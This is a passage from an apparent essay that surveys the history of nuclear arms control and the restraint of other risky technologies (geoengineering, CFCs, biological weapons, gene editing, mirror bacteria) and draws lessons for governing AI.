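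One possibility is that people had some luck before 1962 and then became better at avoiding nuclear war. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, better control of weapons and the growing taboo against using them could all have helped. This explanation is probably closer to the truth than pure skill or pure luck, though the number of years without nuclear war can't prove it.

### Wars that nobody would remember

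The anthropic shadow mentioned earlier may also distort a count of years without nuclear war, since people can only look back on a history they survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads us to underestimate catastrophic risks, though they focus mainly on natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Imagine 200 planets like ours. Over some period, each has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. On average 100 planets have no eruption. The other 100 do, and the inhabitants of ten survive. Of the 110 planets that still have anyone on them, only ten, or one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. If *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, this ratio is

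$$\frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}.$$

The overconfidence that comes from relying on the historical record grows without limit as *Q*, the chance that humanity survives the event, approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history should give us no confidence about the probability of events that would certainly kill everyone. Ćirković had used such events in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) to explain how the past differs from the future. We might suffer an enormous catastrophe tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces of one from yesterday, because we wouldn't be here to find them.

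Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. Survivors should expect to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true risk would suggest. But their long survival is also evidence that the risk is low, and the two effects cancel out.

Suppose the inhabitants of one planet know that an eruption kills everyone nine times out of ten. They look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions. They wonder whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11, the rate they observed, or 1 in 2.

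1. At a risk of 1 in 11, they had a 15% chance of surviving this long. At 1 in 2, they had a chance of about two in a million. Their survival favours the lower risk by about 79,000 to one.
2. Among planets that survive this long, a count of two is about 15 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 2. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe.
3. Together, the evidence favours the lower risk by about 5,000 to one.

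An ordinary coin that landed heads twice in 22 tosses would give exactly the same odds. Thomas says that people who look only at the second step neglect the base rate, like a doctor who considers a test result but forgets how common the disease is.

He also asks whether it matters that the survivors couldn't have observed their own extinction. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where she is safe from Earth's volcanoes. Jill could have found everyone on Earth dead, but she finds the same history as Jack. She can treat Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about the volcanoes, so he should reach the same conclusion.

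Survivors are misleading evidence when someone has selected them for surviving. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns nothing about the diet from the fact that none died of a heart attack before 100. If he had picked the ten at random when they were young, their long lives would be excellent evidence for the diet. Thomas acknowledges that his answer depends partly on a disputed view of how to reason about chances when the outcome affects how many people exist. Still, his comparison with Jill is convincing, because it is hard to name anything she knows about the risk that Jack doesn't.

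Even if Thomas were wrong, the shadow would be faint for nuclear weapons. If Truman had used a few atomic bombs in Korea, almost everyone elsewhere would have survived. With a 50% chance of war and a 90% chance of surviving it, the formula implies that we would underestimate the chance of war by only about 6%. A full-scale war between the superpowers would be far worse. Tegmark cites a climate simulation in which smoke cools the main farming regions by about 20°C for two summers, and he expects only a small fraction of people to survive, but those survivors could still keep records. And if the world had been so dangerous that only a selection effect could explain our survival, we would expect to find some smaller nuclear wars in our past, and there are none.

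The argument matters more for AI, since losing control of a superintelligent system might leave no survivors. But the record for AI is very short. Four years without such a disaster would have a probability of 96% if the annual risk were 1%, and 81% if it were 5%. Those four years are no evidence about the danger if Ćirković and colleagues are right, and very weak evidence if Thomas is right.

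## How states came to limit nuclear weapons

States bargained for years over the agreements that limit nuclear weapons, and many of the people involved left records of what they wanted. This makes it easier to explain why one agreement succeeded and another failed than to explain why there has been no nuclear war. The agreements are also a closer precedent for AI, since several limit what states may build as well as what they may use.

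### Secrecy before the bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard tried to control the bomb before anyone could build one. In 1933 he realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, in which neutrons from one atomic reaction set off the next. He patented the idea in 1934 and, according to AI Impacts, had got the British authorities to accept the patent and keep it secret by 1936. *New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard for the institute. It says he may have wanted to hide the idea or bring it to the military's attention, and that the patent did neither.

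In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, counts only two people who had thought of a chain reaction before then. Three more physicists had the idea within about a week of news of fission spreading. Leo Szilard asked his colleagues to keep their work secret. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results in March and April 1939. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and a military project followed. Secrecy could work only if every leading team took part, but each team could win credit by publishing first.

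Szilard later persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, never discovered their mistake, and relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy may not explain why they never found the mistake, because Soviet physicists published the correct result in a prominent journal in 1940 and the Germans seem not to have noticed. MIRI thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

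Attempts at secrecy also revealed some information. Soviet scientists worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals. In August 1945 the American government released an official account of its project, then removed a sentence about a problem that can stop a reactor from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions and learned that the problem mattered. The attack on Hiroshima revealed one of the most valuable secrets, that a bomb was feasible at all.

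Factories and uranium were much harder to acquire than knowledge. According to Ord, the American programme cost about $1.8 billion and at its peak employed almost one in every thousand people in the country. This difficulty helps explain why later agreements tried to control materials and plants instead of knowledge. The barrier has since shrunk, because small teams after the war built centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times as efficiently as other methods.

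### The plans of 1946

In March 1946 a group of consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspections alone would not work, because an inspector at a national uranium plant would have to judge what the government meant to do with it. They proposed a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own the world's uranium mines and every plant with military uses. A government would then violate the agreement simply by owning such a plant. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no state would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in stages.

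Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the official American version to the United Nations in June. He opened with the line "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original report had relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Baruch wanted swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, that no state could veto in the Security Council.

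He also changed the order of events so that a survey of Soviet resources would come first and the United States would give up very little until later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have withdrawn partway through without losing much.

The order mattered because a survey would have shown American bombers where to aim. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Moscow valued successful control at 3, carrying on with its own bomb at 1, and a survey followed by an American withdrawal at 0. It should then have accepted if it thought Washington was more than one-third likely to finish the process. If the exposure to bombing lowered the value of a withdrawal to −5, Moscow should have accepted only if it thought that likelihood was above three-quarters.

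The Soviet counterproposal was also one-sided, but in the Soviet Union's favor. Andrei Gromyko proposed that states destroy all atomic weapons within three months, when only the United States had any, and that each state's own laws set the penalties for violations. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

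A fairer order might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think it had more than enough reasons to fail, including growing mistrust and conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, they say, American officials had given up hope and both sides were negotiating for propaganda. The dispute over the veto was probably pointless, because the only real punishment for a great power was war, and countries could threaten war without the Security Council's permission. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how a sincere offer between less hostile rivals would have fared.

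### How long a window stays open

Zaidi and Dafoe focus more on why governments considered such a radical idea. They think extreme proposals can become official policy if a technology is spectacularly disruptive and international politics already seems to be in crisis. Both were true in 1945. People expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in any future major war, and the war they had just lived through made ordinary politics look like a failure. Governments were already building new institutions such as the United Nations, and atomic scientists used their sudden fame to campaign for international control.

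Leaders could support cooperation without being idealists. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, had taken a hard line on the bomb and the Soviet Union, but he accepted a cooperative plan after he found that the bomb wasn't helping him in negotiations. This makes such opportunities for cooperation more plausible, because they don't depend on leaders becoming better people. They are also fragile, because a leader who supports cooperation for tactical reasons can drop it when it stops being useful.

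The window produced proposals but no treaty, and it is only one case. Several leaders thought they couldn't stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, rejects the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop it. Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to shape the postwar order. The agency began work in 1957, more than a decade after Hiroshima. Röhrlich adds that states adopted the controls they were willing to accept rather than the most reliable ones available. If governments ever agree on controls for AI, they will probably make a similar choice.

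### Whether agreement needed mutual vulnerability

After the talks failed, nuclear stockpiles grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once each superpower could devastate the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) similarly write that American policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to preserve a lead, and that arms control began after much of that lead had disappeared.

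In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline. That year they also joined Britain in signing a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The three countries had been discussing a complete ban since 1958, but the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check for underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. They settled on banning only the kinds of test that each side could detect from a distance, which left out underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, but both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

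The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 were allowed to keep their weapons, but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted IAEA inspections, and in return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their arsenals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, deliberately keeping both countries vulnerable. Satellites could count long-range missile launchers but not warheads, and a companion agreement froze only the number of launchers. Both sides then put more warheads on each missile.

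Deeper cuts came with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole class of missiles, and START I in 1991. By then inspectors could visit missile sites. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same from the outside, and the 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

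The world's total fell from a peak of about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000 today. This is the largest act of deliberate restraint in the nuclear record, but most of the warheads given up were surplus. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that additional warheads add little strategic value once a state can be sure of retaliating after an attack. Both superpowers had far more than they needed for that. A forecaster can't assume from this that rivals would give up AI systems that still added to their power.

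Mutual vulnerability does not explain everything, however. It can't mean equal arsenals, because in 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The superpowers had also cooperated earlier, joining the IAEA in 1957 and signing a treaty in 1959 that bans nuclear explosions in Antarctica, though neither step required them to give up much. Mutual vulnerability also doesn't explain why well over 100 states without nuclear weapons joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, since most of them could not threaten anyone with a bomb.

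The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have been able to destroy each other since the 1960s, but they signed their main nuclear agreements in a few bursts, and nearly all of those agreements have since ended. Because this ability stayed constant, it can't explain why they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 but not in 1983. Changes of leader, economic trouble in the Soviet Union and warmer relations probably explain more of the timing.

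The evidence better supports a narrower claim that a state that expects to catch up will refuse an agreement that would keep it behind. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban while they were still developing their arsenals, and India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These cases support the earlier warning against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead.

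### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963 John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop the spread succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. The four at the time were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, bringing the total to nine.

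Kennedy was describing what might happen without a successful policy, though people often cite his statement as a failed forecast. Governments then adopted such a policy, and we can't tell from the outcome how much it achieved and how far he had overestimated the demand for bombs.

After the United States built the bomb in 1945, three more states did so in the next 18 years, or one every six years. At that pace, ten or eleven more would have built one between 1963 and 2026. Six did, including South Africa, which later gave up its weapons. This slowdown could be chance, since random arrivals at the old rate would produce six or fewer new nuclear states about 10% of the time. But many more countries could afford a bomb in 1990 than in 1950, so without any controls the pace might well have risen.

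South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, as the Cold War ended and the government prepared to give up white minority rule. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had returned them all to Russia by 1996. Sweden dropped its programme after a long domestic debate. South Korea and Taiwan stopped theirs under heavy pressure from the United States, which also protected them. Libya surrendered its programme in 2003 in exchange for better relations with the West.

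The experiences of Ukraine and Libya may discourage other states from giving up nuclear weapons or programmes. Ukraine gave up its weapons in return for assurances from Russia, America and Britain, and Russia invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's weapons programme and fell in 2011 after Western air forces intervened against him. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons on its soil, and Libya was far from building a bomb, so neither gave up a working deterrent. Even so, governments asked to trade a powerful technology for promises will probably remember both cases.

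Other states got around the controls. India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s although it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors missed most of it because they visited only the sites Iraq had declared, and its full extent came out after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states then gave the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear work. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

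North Korea is the only state that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear member and then built a bomb. Most of the treaty's roughly 190 members would never have built one anyway, so this record is less impressive than it seems. By common counts, about 30 states have at some time explored getting nuclear weapons, and ten have built them. One in three is therefore a more useful base rate for countries that were tempted, though the 30 include both serious programmes and idle studies.

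### After New START

The two largest nuclear powers signed their last agreement, New START, in 2010. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the treaty's main limits for each side were 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it allowed up to 18 inspections a year.

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended the treaty for five years in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia said that it would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and that future talks must include Britain and France. Russia and the United States then stopped exchanging data. The Moscow Times (2026) notes that Putin did not formally withdraw. In September 2025 he offered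 to keep observing the limits if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded "like a good idea", but he never formally accepted the offer.

The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026. PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026) reported that this left the two largest nuclear arsenals without agreed caps for the first time in more than half a century. A few days later, Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Each country can still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspections neither can easily check how many warheads are on each missile, and both have spare warheads in storage.

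In February 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* said there were no active negotiations, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* cited reports that the United States and Russia had agreed to keep talking. Both could be true, because agreeing to talk does not commit either government to a limit. According to the Council, both countries also seemed ready to deploy more weapons.

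One obstacle to a new treaty is the number of countries that others want to include, since each extra party that has to agree makes a deal less likely. Trump wants China to join, although Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* quotes him saying in January that he would make a deal with Russia alone. China says its arsenal is too small for it to join yet, and Russia and the United States hold about 86% of the world's warheads. Russia wants Britain and France to take part, but VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that Emmanuel Macron announced plans to enlarge the French arsenal and said France would no longer disclose its size.

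In October Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen the following month, and the Kremlin called for urgent talks. On 16 November RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026) reported that the American ambassador to NATO thought a new treaty with all the nuclear powers was possible, but these statements are still far from an actual limit on any country's weapons.

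Restraint on testing has weakened, but it has lasted better than the caps. Between 1999 and 2025 North Korea was the only state known to have exploded a nuclear device. A treaty banning all nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 Trump ordered the United States to resume testing, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

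Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold a review conference about every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. In 2022, this was because Russia objected to passages about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that its troops had occupied. Members scheduled the next conference for April and May 2026, less than three months after New START expired. That expiry left the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, with no binding limits on their arsenals, although both had promised to negotiate disarmament.

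### What the successful agreements had in common

| Agreement | Who would have been left behind | Main way to check | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 (failed) | The Soviet Union | Surveys and inspections, starting with Soviet resources | American bombs, until a late stage |
| Test ban, 1963 | France and China, which refused to sign | Detection from a distance | Underground tests |
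| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | States without the bomb, most of which joined | Inspectors at declared sites | Five existing arsenals |
| Superpower limits, 1972 | Neither superpower | Satellites | Warheads on each missile |
| New START, 2010 | Neither signatory | Data exchanges and inspections | Shorter-range weapons and other states' arsenals |

In every agreement that took effect, the parties could check the central promise by means they already had or were willing to accept. They often managed this by leaving out what they couldn't check that way, such as underground tests in 1963 and warheads in 1972. This made agreement possible, but it also shifted the competition to the weapons and tests that the agreements didn't cover.

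The successful agreements also gave the most important states a reason to stay. The superpowers accepted rough equality. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted a permanent disadvantage in return for benefits, and many cared more about keeping the weapons from their neighbours than about having them. A country can therefore accept a weaker position, provided it gains enough by doing so and doesn't expect to take the lead soon.

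None of these conditions guarantees an agreement. In 2026 Russia and the United States let the last limits on their nuclear weapons lapse, even though they knew how to inspect each other's weapons. Verification was not always necessary either. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any inspections. Both wanted to be rid of the weapons, and they worried less about the other side cheating than about losing control of the weapons as the Soviet Union broke up.

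## When other dangerous technologies were restrained and when they were not

Bush and Gorbachev discarded weapons they no longer wanted, which takes less restraint than giving up something one still wants. Grace's project, AI Impacts, has looked to other fields for examples of the latter. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them. A firm qualifies if it drops a product because strangers might get hurt, but not if it does so because the product would lose money. AI companies face a similar choice when people ask them to slow down for everyone's sake.

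Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, has investigated three cases so far: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

### Three temptations

No government has tried the geoengineering that Heninger studied, which would involve spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

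Opponents stopped solar geoengineering at an early stage. Until 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists still oppose the idea, public funders rarely pay for research on it, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Researchers tried twice between 2010 and 2023 to run tests in the stratosphere, and neither test happened. Governments seem unwilling to use the technique until outdoor tests have measured its risks. Opponents block those tests, and a climate scientist told Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) that they do so partly because they fear what the tests will lead to.

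AI Impacts thinks the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of unchecked warming. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering assessing risks in the era of planetary security* (2025) is more cautious because it considers current governance unfit for the changes involved. The temptation for a country to act alone is weaker than the global benefit suggests. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year by doing so, which is 100 to 1,000 times less than the world would gain. A norm among scientists doesn't bind everybody else, however. According to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*, a start-up called Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. Nobody stopped the company, though the balloons were far too small to affect the climate.

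Countries have made very different choices about nuclear power. AI Impacts' nuclear study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (Heninger, 2023), describes how France embraced it after the 1973 oil crisis and eventually got about 70% of its electricity from it. Italians voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and their government closed all four of the country's plants by 1990. Germany decided to give it up after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. According to one estimate Heninger cites, closing half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. By the same estimate, the closures avoided waste and accident risks worth about $0.2 billion a year.

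The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger estimates that, under different rules, generating a fifth of American electricity from nuclear power instead of coal would save $16 billion a year. Replacing natural gas would save little, because gas has become cheap.

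Not everyone accepts that the stricter rules were a mistake. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) defend the principles behind radiation safety rules against their critics and argue that governments are undermining nuclear regulation to serve AI. If they are right, some of the savings that AI Impacts counts as forgone could only have been made by reducing safety. The loosening of the rules also suggests that restraint can weaken when new demand makes a technology more attractive.

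In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can show within two months whether the vaccine works. AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months and might have prevented 90,000 to 110,000 American deaths, though another of its methods gives about 20,000. About 38,000 people offered to take part. The study attributes the delay to the ethics boards that review medical research, which risk disgrace if they approve a trial that goes wrong and get almost no credit if a trial goes well.

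This example is weaker than it looks. The study assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but it also says that preparation takes at least eight months. If they had started in March, they would have been ready in November at the earliest, the month in which Pfizer and Moderna announced results from ordinary trials. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) reports that the American government and Johnson & Johnson each paid for a strain of the virus to use in challenge trials, but neither strain was ready in time to help. Pfizer and Moderna had little temptation to run challenge trials, because the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary trials were fast enough. British researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial in 2021. It had 36 volunteers, according to Rohrig and Eyal's *A new day for human challenge trials?*.

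AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges a similar doubt about all three cases. The technologies were very valuable to society, but it isn't clear that anyone able to use them could have captured much of that value. The post still concludes that social norms can be a powerful restraint, particularly when regulators enforce them and don't share in the profits.

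### Ozone

Manufacturers had used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), British scientists reported in 1985 that the layer was thinning dramatically over Antarctica each spring.

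Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required rich countries to halve their CFC use by the end of the century, and later amendments required a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The World Meteorological Organization says countries have withdrawn 99% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026).

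Substitutes made CFCs much easier to restrict. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits for years but backed an international agreement in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. But it would have had trouble selling them while competitors still offered cheap CFCs, so it had a reason to want a rule that applied to everyone.

The treaty also used trade to discourage countries from staying out. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop buying products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Suppose staying out saves a country $30 million a year but costs it $1 million in lost exports for every 1% of the world market that members account for. The country is better off joining once members account for more than 30% of the market. Trade measures can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance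 game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. Rich countries also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch away from CFCs.

The ozone layer's recovery is slow but measurable. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites an American scientist's estimate that ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third relative to pre-hole levels since peaking around 2000. WMO expects the Antarctic ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2066. The hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusually strong polar winds. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes a scientist who thinks the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million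 square miles larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000.

The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Air measurements showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and emissions fell again after the findings became public. Detecting such violations depends on measuring stations, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO has warned that the ability to track recovery is disappearing.

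The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are delaying the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these chemicals and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

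### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, including their development and production. But it had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, had a veto.

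Richard Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary and worried that cheap germ weapons would mostly help weaker states, so the United States gave up fairly little by ending the programme.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the programme when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in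 1992.

Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who also defected, wrote that he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too, until he toured their abandoned sites in 1991. If Soviet leaders shared this belief, inspections in both countries might have reassured them as well as exposed their own programme. But they may have wanted the weapons regardless, and inspections would have been difficult because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

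The convention still did some good. Most governments don't appear to have biological weapons, and no country openly defends having them. But it failed to restrain one of the two most powerful countries that had promised to obey it, and for years other countries couldn't be sure of the violation.

### Biologists who stopped first

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Although nobody had been hurt, they asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, until somebody had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

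The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 roughly 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The American government made similar rules a condition of its research grants in 1976, and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

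Asilomar is a counterexample to the claim that people act only after a disaster. But the pause was short, only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and there was hardly any biotechnology industry to object. A scientist who broke the pause would have gained little without publishing, and publishing would have revealed the breach. Soviet weapons scientists had no need to publish, and soon used the new methods in secret.

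Human germline editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born from an edited embryo the following year.

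Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating the first gene-edited babies, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. A 2020 survey of 96 countries with relevant policies found that 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with possible exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed it. By the end of 2025, nobody else had publicly claimed to have produced a child from an edited embryo. But commercial interest was growing. Preventive, an American start-up, announced in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing, though it said it would first study whether the technique could be safe.

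The norm against heritable gene editing was Grace's best example of restraint, and it remains a good one despite the breach, which affected three children. The norm kept almost everybody from trying. A norm that fails once in several years is adequate for that kind of harm, but not for a technology that could cause a worldwide catastrophe the first time somebody uses it. The incentive to edit embryos was also modest, because most couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead.

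Mirror bacteria might be such a technology. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They recommended that nobody create one and that funders refuse to support attempts. Some of them had worked towards creating mirror life.

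As of 2026, no treaty bans mirror bacteria, so restraint still depends mainly on scientists and funders. Researchers have found it easier to agree that nobody should build the organism than to decide which earlier steps to give up, because some mirror molecules could make useful, long-lasting drugs. The scientists who gave the warning thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so the lack of one today is no evidence that restraint works, but they did raise the alarm impressively early.

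### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Case | Incentive | Actors | Substitutes | Verification | Visible harm beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Large states, and start-ups on a tiny scale | Cutting emissions, at a higher cost | Easy at full scale | None | No large-scale use |
| Nuclear power | Billions a year for some countries | Dozens of states | Coal, gas, renewables | Easy | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Italy and Germany stopped, France didn't |
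| COVID-19 challenge trials | Disputed | A few companies and agencies | Ordinary trials | Easy | Earlier abuses in medical research | None until 2021 |
| CFCs | Moderate | A few dozen producers, users everywhere | Good ones within years | Fairly easy | Ozone hole | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Biological weapons | Moderate for nuclear powers | A few programmes, many capable states | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | Japanese attacks on China in the 1940s | Secret Soviet programme |
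| Recombinant DNA | Scientific prestige | A small number of laboratories | Waiting a few months | Hard | None | Pause held, then rules |
| Germline editing | Small for most people | Many clinics and laboratories | Embryo screening | Hard | None | One known offender |
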